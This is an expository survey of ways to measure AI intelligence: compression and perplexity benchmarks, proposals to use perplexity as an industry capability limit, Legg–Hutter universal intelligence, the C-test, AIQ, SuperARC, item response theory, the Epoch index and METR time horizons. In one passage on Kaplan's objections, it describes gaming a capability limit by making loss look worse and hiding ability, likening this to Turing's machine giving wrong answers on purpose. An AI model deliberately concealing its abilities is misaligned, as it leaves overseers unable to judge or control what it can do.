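Mahoney tested seven ordinary compression programs, none of them written to be intelligent, on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, after reducing both books to Shannon's 27 characters. The best program, rkive, needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice* and 1.94 for Hardy's novel, over 40 per cent more than Cover and King's upper limit for people.

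A low score is stronger evidence of knowledge if it comes from something other than clever bookkeeping, so Mahoney ran two checks. In one, each program compressed the Hardy novel whole and then as two separate halves. A program that learns from the first half should compress the whole book into less space than the two halves combined. The best learner shrank the whole book to about 95 per cent of the combined size of its compressed halves, and the better compressors generally learned more.

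In the other check, Mahoney scrambled the text by swapping pairs of letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. The swaps are reversible, so the scrambled book contains as much information as the original, but a program that relies on spelling, grammar or the flow of topics should compress it less well. The output grew most for the better compressors, so their advantage came at least partly from the structure of English. Seven programs and two Victorian novels are a small sample, but the result is direct evidence of what the score measures, which benchmark developers often don't provide.

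Mahoney's theorem concerns perfect compression. It shows that a machine whose probabilities exactly match those of people could converse as they do, by calculating how likely each reply is to follow each question. Neither the theorem nor either experiment shows that a program halfway to a perfect compression score is halfway to conversing like a person.

### A gigabyte of Wikipedia

In 2006 Mahoney started the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which ranks programs by how much they compress the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia archive. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter, co-author of the 2007 survey of intelligence tests, funds the related Hutter Prize, which now uses the same file. Unlike the benchmark, the prize limits entrants' computing time and memory.

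Mahoney chose a billion bytes for several reasons. At one bit per character, the file would shrink to about a billion bits, the storage Turing had predicted for a machine that played the imitation game well. A billion bytes is also roughly the amount of language a person processes in a lifetime. Finally, a much larger file would let a program predict sentences simply by counting how often they had appeared.

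Both contests count the size of the decompressor, the program that restores the original file, as part of the result. Otherwise an entrant could put the whole text inside the decompressor, submit an empty compressed file and get a perfect score. This would be a small-scale version of Block's table of conversations. With the decompressor counted, storing knowledge in it improves the result only if that knowledge saves more bits than it takes up. Mahoney considered keeping the test file secret instead, but then outsiders could not check the results.

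| Program | Original size divided by compressed size | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Standard zip | About 3 | About 2.6 |
| Hutter Prize winner, early 2024 | 8.88 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark leader, early 2024 (nncp) | 9.35 | 0.86 |

Liu extrapolated from the winning entries and expected the compression ratio to level off at about ten. Nobody can prove where the limit is, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given file.

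The benchmark leader, nncp, is a neural network of the same general type as a large language model, but much smaller. It has about 200 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. Storing them in the decompressor would probably take more space than the compressed file, so nncp starts untrained and learns from each passage after encoding it. The decompressor repeats the same learning in the same order, which takes about three days on a fast graphics card.

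nncp's score of 0.86 bits is below Mahoney's estimate of 1 bit for people, but that doesn't show that nncp predicts better than people do. The Wikipedia file contains formatting codes and timestamps as well as prose, and nobody has tested people on it.

The largest language models can't compete in this contest, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up hundreds of gigabytes, hundreds of times the size of the file. Developers of these models measure cross-entropy on held-out text, which is text they kept out of the training data, and ignore the size of the model. Held-out text is in effect the secret file that Mahoney had rejected. It stops a model from scoring well by memorising, but outsiders have to trust the developer's choice of text and its claim that the model never saw it.

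### Whether better predictors do better on other tests

Language models that predict text better generally answer questions better too. When researchers compared models of different sizes during training, perplexity was a better guide to the models' behaviour than their size or the amount of computation used to train them.

The relation between cross-entropy and scores on individual benchmarks is less tidy, partly because of how benchmarks turn probabilities into marks. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 30 per cent and each of the others about 23 per cent. The model gets the mark. If a later version gives the right answer 90 per cent, its loss falls from 1.74 bits to 0.15, but it gets the same mark. A model that improves from 20 per cent to 24 still gets nothing. Most progress leaves a given mark unchanged until a small improvement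 flips it. A study of five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks found that converting probabilities into marks explained much of the difficulty in predicting benchmark results from cross-entropy.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) compared the perplexity of 19 models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The models' developers had published their parameters, which numbered from 8 billion to a trillion. The perplexity figures are for the base model, the version that exists after pretraining, in which a model learns only to predict text. Developers then use other methods, especially reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success on a task.

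A formula using perplexity and release date accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the index. Among models with equal perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something that perplexity doesn't measure, probably better training after the first stage. The estimate covers only 18 months, and the leading companies' closed models may differ.

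OpenAI's models show the gap more plainly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (cross-entropy) but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years did not show up in perplexity.

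### Why people can't compress files

People understand language very well, but nobody could compress a novel by hand into a million bits and then restore it exactly. In a 2007 exchange on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, David Clark argued that a test humans can't pass is a poor test, because the point is to recognise something close to human intelligence.

Mahoney answered that people fail at the easy part of coding text, which requires the sender and receiver to calculate exactly the same probabilities. A computer can repeat a calculation exactly, but human brains are noisy and keep changing as people learn and forget. The hard part is estimating the probabilities, and people do that whenever they notice that a sentence sounds wrong. Guessing and betting games measure this ability without requiring anyone to produce a code. This seems right, and it explains why the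 human baseline has to come from a different procedure than the machine's score.

Another contributor, Mark Waser, objected that exact compression tests more than understanding. A person who reads a paragraph remembers its meaning and forgets the wording, whereas a compressor has to reproduce every word. Mahoney replied that wording adds little to the compressed size. If there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence with the same meaning, specifying one of them takes only log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. Waser thought that handling the alternatives efficiently for every possible sentence would require far more knowledge than that. Mahoney also had a practical reason to require exact copies. If a program could restore the meaning in different words, the test would again need judges to decide whether it had succeeded.

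### Predictors and agents

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in many environments, but a compressor could predict text very well without having a goal or taking an action. Mahoney answers this objection by drawing on Hutter's 2000 theorem about an ideal agent that receives rewards from an unknown environment which a computer could simulate. The agent's best strategy is to assume that the environment follows the shortest program consistent with everything observed so far. Finding that program means compressing the agent's experience perfectly.

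The ideal agent in the theorem compresses its own observations, including the results of its actions, and uses the resulting predictions to plan. A text compressor does not plan, and the theorem does not show how much a better but still imperfect predictor would help an imperfect planner. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that prediction and planning can improve separately. But a language model trained only to predict text has proved a very good starting point for building an agent, so the objection that compression leaves out planning is weaker than it was in 2007.

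On the same mailing list, a contributor who signed as Ben G, almost certainly Goertzel, agreed that really impressive compression would be a sign of advanced general intelligence. But he thought that improving existing compressors step by step was like trying to reach the moon by improving pogo sticks, and that a different architecture would be needed. He was partly right, since the compressors of 2007 mostly combined statistics about which characters follow which, and the best ones now use neural networks. But the compression score didn't hinder this change, and it reflected the advantage of neural networks, much as shared tests had in speech recognition. In November 2023 Mahoney wrote that the benchmark rested on the claim that text prediction is all a machine needs to pass the Turing Test, and that the results were now proving useful.

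### Different tokens, different texts

Two perplexity figures are comparable only if both models split the text into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models each need 600 bits to encode a passage of 900 characters. The first splits the passage into 200 tokens, so it needs 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 8. The second splits it into 180 tokens, so it needs 3.33 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 10. The second looks worse, but both predict the passage equally well, at 0.67 bits per character.

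Converting to bits per character or per byte solves this problem, and Liu wishes developers would always report results in these units. Ivanov similarly adjusted for the tokeniser. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published figures may not account for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o.

The choice of text also affects the score, and no conversion can remove this effect. Computer code is more predictable than a novel, and a model trained mostly on code will do better on code. OpenAI measures its models on text from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that recent gains might partly reflect a greater emphasis on code in training. Ivanov tested this on the open models, using web pages, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three collections were closely related, and the main result hardly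 changed. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

For most of its history, the prediction score was a tool for researchers. In late 2026 it became part of an argument about whether companies should limit how capable their AI systems become.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity measurements going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Pachocki proposed that companies use perplexity to compare their models and to set common limits, which nobody would cross until methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached agreed milestones.

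Pachocki gave the figures as log-perplexity, which is cross-entropy per token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, models showed new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 a model began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. He expected further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

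Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, analysed the data from 13 of the models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the later rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take between five and six months. The evidence for this acceleration comes from a few recent models and a small amount of held-out text, and Ord has questioned whether the measurement produced the shape of the curve.

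Pachocki acknowledged that companies use different test texts, that perplexity has no direct connection with practical tasks, and that letting a model reason at length before answering improves its answers without changing its perplexity. Nobody knows the entropy of the test text either, which sets the lowest possible score. As scores approach that limit, a small fall might accompany a large gain in ability. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

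On 30 November chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Their post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

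The comparison with IQ is imperfect because an IQ score is defined by how other people did on the same test, whereas OpenAI's scale has no human score on it. Shannon's and Cover and King's subjects predicted ordinary prose one character at a time, and their results can't be converted into a log-perplexity on one company's code. A limit at 0.70 would therefore restrict how well a model may predict that code, without establishing how far the model may exceed people. To establish that, someone would have to test models at each level against people on other tasks.

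Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three problems with using it as a limit.

The first was that loss "misses a lot about what makes models capable". Large-scale reinforcement learning had brought big gains on the Epoch index with almost no change in loss. Ivanov's results support this. They suggest that if perplexity stopped falling and other progress continued at its recent rate, open models would still improve about half as fast as before. Ivanov therefore thinks a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, assuming the finding carries over to closed models, but that this might still be better than nothing.

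Kaplan's second objection was that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z. Developers ordinarily gain nothing from a worse score, but a limit on the score would give them a reason to hide ability, as Turing's machine hid its own by giving wrong answers to sums. Kaplan thought that companies could also game a measure like the Epoch index, but would lose more by doing so.

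Finally, if companies limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. He wrote that loss was still "a far better metric" of what models can do, and did not suggest returning to the older idea of limiting total training computation.

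## Scores weighted by the complexity of the task

A text-prediction score needs no judge, but it still depends on people because people wrote the text. Even a very clever visitor from another planet would do badly at predicting English. In the late 1990s José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, tried to build an intelligence test that favoured no language or culture. He used the theory of computation to calculate the difficulty of each question, rather than counting how many people got it wrong.

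### Puzzles with a calculated difficulty

IQ tests often ask people to continue a series such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses this example to show that the "correct" answer is the one that follows from the simplest rule. The preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is called Occam's razor.

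IQ test designers usually rely on intuition to decide which rule for a series is simplest. Kolmogorov complexity defines the complexity of a series as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print 0 in a loop, while a long random series has high complexity because no program much shorter than the series can print it. No general method can find this length for every series, because some candidate programs run forever and no method can always tell which.

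Hernández-Orallo's C-test (the C stands for comprehension) uses a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that also counts running time:

*Kt*(*x*) = the smallest value, over all programs *p* that print *x*, of length(*p*) + log₂ time(*p*)

Length is in bits, and time is the number of steps the program takes. Doubling the running time adds one bit to the total. Including time makes the calculation possible, because a searcher who has found a program with a total of 20 can abandon any other program after 2²⁰ steps, or about a million.

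*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives sample items from the C-test. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and alternates between two series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other skipping every second letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. The C-test includes a series only if no other rule of similar complexity explains it, so each item has one defensible answer.

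People's results on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test, so the calculated items seem to measure much the same thing in people as ordinary ones. This is much less certain for machines. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could score reasonably well on IQ tests. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* describes a program that looks for short explanations using limited computing resources. The program solved 28 of the 38 number series in a standard IQ test, which is above the human average, while the mathematical packages Maple, Mathematica and WolframAlpha solved 9, 9 and 12. People who are good at such series tend to be good at many other things, but a program may be able to do nothing else. When the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to evaluate their systems, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012)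 replied with *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*.

The C-test also leaves out action. The person taking it predicts the next letter in a series, and nothing they do changes what comes next. Legg and Hutter objected that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

### A sum over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter's own measure, universal intelligence, replaces the series with environments in which the test-taker, or agent, can act. In each round the agent receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. In a simple example from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, a ball appears in one of three cells, and a chimpanzee with three buttons gets a banana if it presses the one that matches the cell. Nobody has to explain the goal, because the agent can learn it from the rewards. Legg and Hutter thought that almost any game or problem could take this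 form.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment |
| *E* | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *K*(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
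| 2^(−*K*(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| *V*(π, μ) | The total reward that π can expect to earn in μ |

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight so that agents would benefit, on average, from using Occam's razor. They could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all have the same positive weight. To illustrate, they imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, so by the thirteenth round a sensible player says yes every time. But in that round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive, although saying yes was still the more intelligent choice. A game with a hidden exception takes a longer program to describe than the same game without one, so it has less weight, and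 surviving it adds little to a player's total score.

The formula ranks some familiar machines sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it earns rewards only at chess and chess has a small weight. A crude program that remembers which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theorem on prediction and planning, has the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it.

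A toy case with only three environments shows how the weights work.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 5 | 0.031 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 10 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.119 | 0.104 |

Agent B does much better in two of the three environments, but Agent A gets the higher total because it does better in the simplest one. The third environment adds less than 0.001 to either total, so an agent could fail there completely with almost no effect on its score.

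### Whose programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists call the chosen language, or the abstract computer that runs it, the reference machine. Suppose another language takes 5 bits to describe the first environment and 3 to describe the second. Agent A's total falls to 0.053 and B's rises to 0.132, so B now ranks above A, although neither the agents nor the environments have changed.

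Legg and Hutter's defence is that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the translator's length to any complexity, and they expect that length to be small for reasonable machines. This is a good defence when the complexities are large, but universal intelligence uses the complexity as an exponent, so a translator of only 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

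Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculated that the measure would also give some 95 per cent of its total weight to the simplest 16 or so environments, those with a complexity of 4 or less. An agent's score would depend mostly on what a few tiny programs happened to do, and a brilliant agent that was bad at simple tasks would get a low score. Anyone free to choose the programming language used to measure complexity could make almost any agent score well by picking one that gave the shortest programs to the environments that suited it.

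The computer scientist Bill Hibbard pointed out this problem in 2009 and proposed leaving out environments below some minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replied that nobody knows where to set the minimum, and that a test without simple environments could not measure weak agents.

### Two computable versions

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness accepted that some reference machines give absurd results, but thought a simple, natural one would behave sensibly. To find out, they built a working test and called its score the algorithmic intelligence quotient (AIQ).

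They used BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, and generated each environment as a random program, symbol by symbol. The chance of getting a particular program halves with each extra bit of its length, so simpler environments turn up more often, in the proportion the weighting requires. The tester can therefore take a plain average of the agent's rewards without calculating any complexities. This saves a lot of computation, because finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program for the C-test had required running more than two trillion programs.

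In each round, the BF program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in a round. They ran every remaining program twice, the second time with the sign of each reward flipped, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

The experiment compared six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked in the expected order. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, an agent that learned which action earned the highest average reward, three increasingly refined versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and an approximation of AIXI. The AIXI approximation learned slowly and did not lead in shorter runs. The order stayed the same after small changes to the reference machine, such as a different number of symbols.

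This result modestly supports the test. Legg and Veness already knew roughly which agents were better, and every variation they tried was a version of BF, so the result does little to answer the reference-machine objection. They acknowledged that they had only one data point. The test does look useful for continuous feedback, because a developer can run the old and new versions of an agent on the same programs, which removes much of the luck from the comparison.

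Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and still get a score, though a longer test gives a more precise score. They wanted it to work for any person, animal or machine, however slow or clever. They excluded environments in which the agent's actions make no difference to its rewards, as in a draughts position where every move loses. They also limited how long an environment could take to respond. The test adjusts the complexity of its environments to suit the agent, which avoids sampling mostly trivial ones.

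*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes using games as the set of environments. Because Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, it suggests weights that also take running time into account.

### Twenty people and a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of the anytime test to 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department and to a Q-learning program. The program started with no knowledge of the test and kept a running estimate of how much reward followed each action in each situation.

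Each exercise took place on a set of three to nine connected cells, which the people saw as coloured squares. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The player could see both but had to work out which was which. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used neutral symbols for both, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have helped the people. Everyone played seven exercises of 20 to 80 moves, 350 moves in all, and the score was the average reward per move. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and random play would give 0 on average.

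The program averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment was small, but a large difference is unlikely, since the reported statistics imply a 95 per cent interval from a lead of about 0.09 for the program to a lead of about 0.05 for the people. Both did worse on more complex patterns. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for the program, so the calculated complexity captured some of the difficulty.

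The researchers had chosen the program's settings by trying 400 combinations on similar exercises, which gave it one advantage, but they didn't think this explained the result. They considered Q-learning not very intelligent, so they thought a test that ranks it level with university staff must be missing something. Legg and Veness suspected that the randomly generated patterns suited algorithms better than people.

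Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues offered another explanation in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*. Human intelligence developed among other intelligent beings, and a short random program is extremely unlikely to contain one. They described a remedy, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, in which random agents share an environment, the better scorers survive into the next round, and this repeats until the agents being tested are among other capable agents.

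These explanations are plausible, but they create a problem for a test that was meant to make no reference to people. The researchers rejected the result because they already knew that people were more intelligent than the program. If a universal test is acceptable only when people beat simple programs, it still uses people as the standard, though less openly than the imitation game does. The alternative is to accept the result and conclude that people have no great advantage in simple abstract worlds where past experience helps little. That may well be true, but then the score measures something narrower than what most people mean by intelligence.

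Hibbard, a co-author of the paper, proposed another way to avoid weights. In matching pennies, the agent tries to predict whether its opponent will choose heads or tails. Hibbard sorted computer opponents into classes by how much computing they used, and the agent's score is the highest class in which it beats every opponent. This keeps a few tiny programs from dominating the total, but the test measures only one skill. It also fails if an opponent can use truly random bits, because no agent can then expect to win more than half the rounds.

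### Current models and a 2026 revival

Developers of language models rarely report scores of this kind, and cost is probably one reason. An AIQ test with 10,000 programs and 100,000 rounds each needs a billion actions. At a tenth of a cent per action, the test would cost a million dollars. Another likely reason is that these tests start every agent from nothing, whereas much of a language model's ability comes from what it has already learned.

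Legg and Hutter suggested a way to include knowledge. The tester could measure complexity relative to background information such as Wikipedia, so that an environment counts as simple if it is easy to describe to someone who has read the encyclopedia. But people would again have to choose the background.

The approach returned in 2026, when Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, published a test for language models in *Nature Communications*. They gave each model 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. The score is

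φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model found a correct and genuine formula, ρ₂ is the share it reproduced only by listing the positions of the 1s, and ρ₃ is the share it copied out. Each δ is a number from 0 to 1 that is larger when the formulas compress the sequences better.

ChatGPT-4.5 scored 0.042, the highest of any language model. It reproduced all 100 sequences, but always by listing positions. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5 reproduced none and scored 0.000. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concluded that models can get worse at basic reasoning while improving on human-centred tests.

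That conclusion is hard to accept. Copying a short row of digits is trivial for these models, and several older ones scored about 0.008 just by copying every sequence. A total failure by the newer models more likely reflects how they understood the instructions, or how the researchers checked the answers, than a loss of ability. The scores hardly changed when the researchers resampled the sequences, which is evidence of reliability but not of construct validity.

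The only perfect score, 1.000, went to the researchers' own method, which estimates complexity by running a very large number of small programs. They say it excels "by design", since they also used it to measure how well the other systems compressed the sequences. The collection of small programs serves as the reference machine, so no other system was likely to match the method on its own scale. The penalty for copying is also questionable, because the shortest description of a short sequence with no pattern is a copy of it. The models did much better on sequences of whole numbers, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues left these out of the main score because they thought the models had memorised them. The researchers did not give the test to people and did not necessarily expect them to do well.

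## From right-or-wrong questions to a scale

Tests based on Kolmogorov complexity give each task a difficulty before anyone attempts it. Developers of ordinary benchmarks rarely try this. They collect a few hundred questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and report the percentage right. Each question is therefore a small pass-fail test, and the scale comes entirely from how the developers combine the marks. Different ways of combining them can make the same models look close together or far apart, and the same progress look steady or sudden.

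### Averaging the marks

A plain average counts every item equally, so on a benchmark of 544 questions each right answer adds about 0.18 percentage points to the score. If a model gets 68.7 per cent right, the formula used earlier for win rates gives a 95 per cent interval of about 3.9 points either way.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models a test of that length and reported 4.4 points either way for the model with that score. Their interval is wider because the questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model that fails one variant is slightly more likely to fail the others, so the test supplies less information than 544 unrelated questions would. To allow for this, they repeatedly drew whole groups at random, recalculated the score each time and measured how much it varied.

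The average also depends on the mix of questions. Adding hard questions to a benchmark can lower every model's score, though no model has got worse. If one model scored 70 per cent on one benchmark and another scored 40 per cent on a different one, nobody can tell which model is better without knowing how hard each benchmark is. Such comparisons are common because few laboratories run every model on every test.

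### Ability minus difficulty

Examiners met this problem long before AI researchers did, since pupils often sit different papers. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, on one scale. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) carries the method over to AI by putting AI systems in the pupils' place and tasks such as video games in the place of questions. In its common two-parameter form,

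chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the test-taker's ability and *D* is the difficulty of the question. The third number, *a*, is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance rises as ability overtakes difficulty. A further version adds a minimum chance for questions that people can guess, such as 25 per cent when there are four options. With *a* equal to 1 and no guessing, the formula gives these chances:

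| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a computer estimates them by starting with guesses and adjusting those until the formula fits the marks as closely as possible.

The scale can link tests that have no questions in common if one model has taken both. Suppose model A scored 50 per cent on benchmark X, model B scored 50 per cent on benchmark Y, and a third model scored 73 per cent on X and 27 per cent on Y. According to the table, the third model is one unit above X and one unit below Y, so Y is two units harder than X. A is level with X and B is level with Y, so B is two units above A. The formula predicts that B, which has never taken X, would score about 88 per cent on it.

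The comparison depends on the model that took both benchmarks. If its developers had trained it specially for X, the calculation would make Y look harder than it is and overestimate B's ability. Analysts therefore want many models to take both tests, so that any one model's peculiarities matter less.

The formula also stretches the ends of the percentage scale. Going from 50 to 51 per cent takes 0.04 of a unit of ability, while going from 98 to 99 per cent takes 0.7. The larger figure makes sense because going from 98 to 99 per cent halves the model's mistakes. Because of this stretching, a few wrongly marked questions can badly distort the ability estimate for a model near the top of a benchmark.

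### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this formula to combine 38 benchmarks into one scale. They simplified the method by treating a whole benchmark as a single item, so a model's average score replaces its chance of answering correctly. A benchmark's difficulty is then the ability at which a model would score 50 per cent. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a low *a*, because a model's average score rises slowly as its ability improves.

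The dataset covers 179 models but has only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what it would have if every model had been tested on every benchmark. It leaves out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because they share too few benchmarks with the other models.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if every ability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if every ability and difficulty doubles while every *a* halves. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an *a* of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with newer data and a different zero and unit. GPT-4o's score of 127 and o3's 149, compared earlier with their pretraining loss, are on this index.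 The 17 per cent difference between them doesn't measure how much more capable o3 is, because a different zero would give a different percentage.

A scale that combines easy and hard benchmarks can track progress for much longer than any one benchmark. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score about zero on a very hard mathematics test, and two strong recent models would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, but the combined scale separates both pairs. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

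The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They made this assumption for simplicity and then checked how much it distorted the results. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted formula accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on average. The errors followed a pattern. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are also unreliable. Hardly any model does well on these benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues suspect that the method overstates their difficulty.

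In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch gave these two and four other models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, and Astra's average mark was 17 points below Fable's. Two models can reach the same index number by being good at different things, so the number isn't enough to predict which of them will be better at a particular job.

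People also use the index to measure how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a report in which METR found that Anthropic's progress on the index had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR estimated the speed-up in capabilities at between 1.3 and 3 times.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale fit for claims of this kind. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a unit of a capability score may not always represent the same amount of improvement. Item response theory does give its units a constant meaning, though a narrow one. On a question with *a* equal to 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. The formula doesn't establish whether equal steps in those odds are equal steps in anything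 people care about. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another preserves a ranking of models, but not a claim that one is improving "twice as fast" as another.

### Measuring difficulty in minutes

METR tried to solve the problem of units by measuring ability in human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it as item response theory with an outside anchor. The Epoch index can include almost any benchmark, but its scores have no everyday meaning. METR's results are easier to interpret because they are in minutes of human work, but the method only covers tasks that people have timed or whose length experts can estimate.

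The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks each result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person affects less. An AI agent, which is a model with tools that it can use over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

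ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

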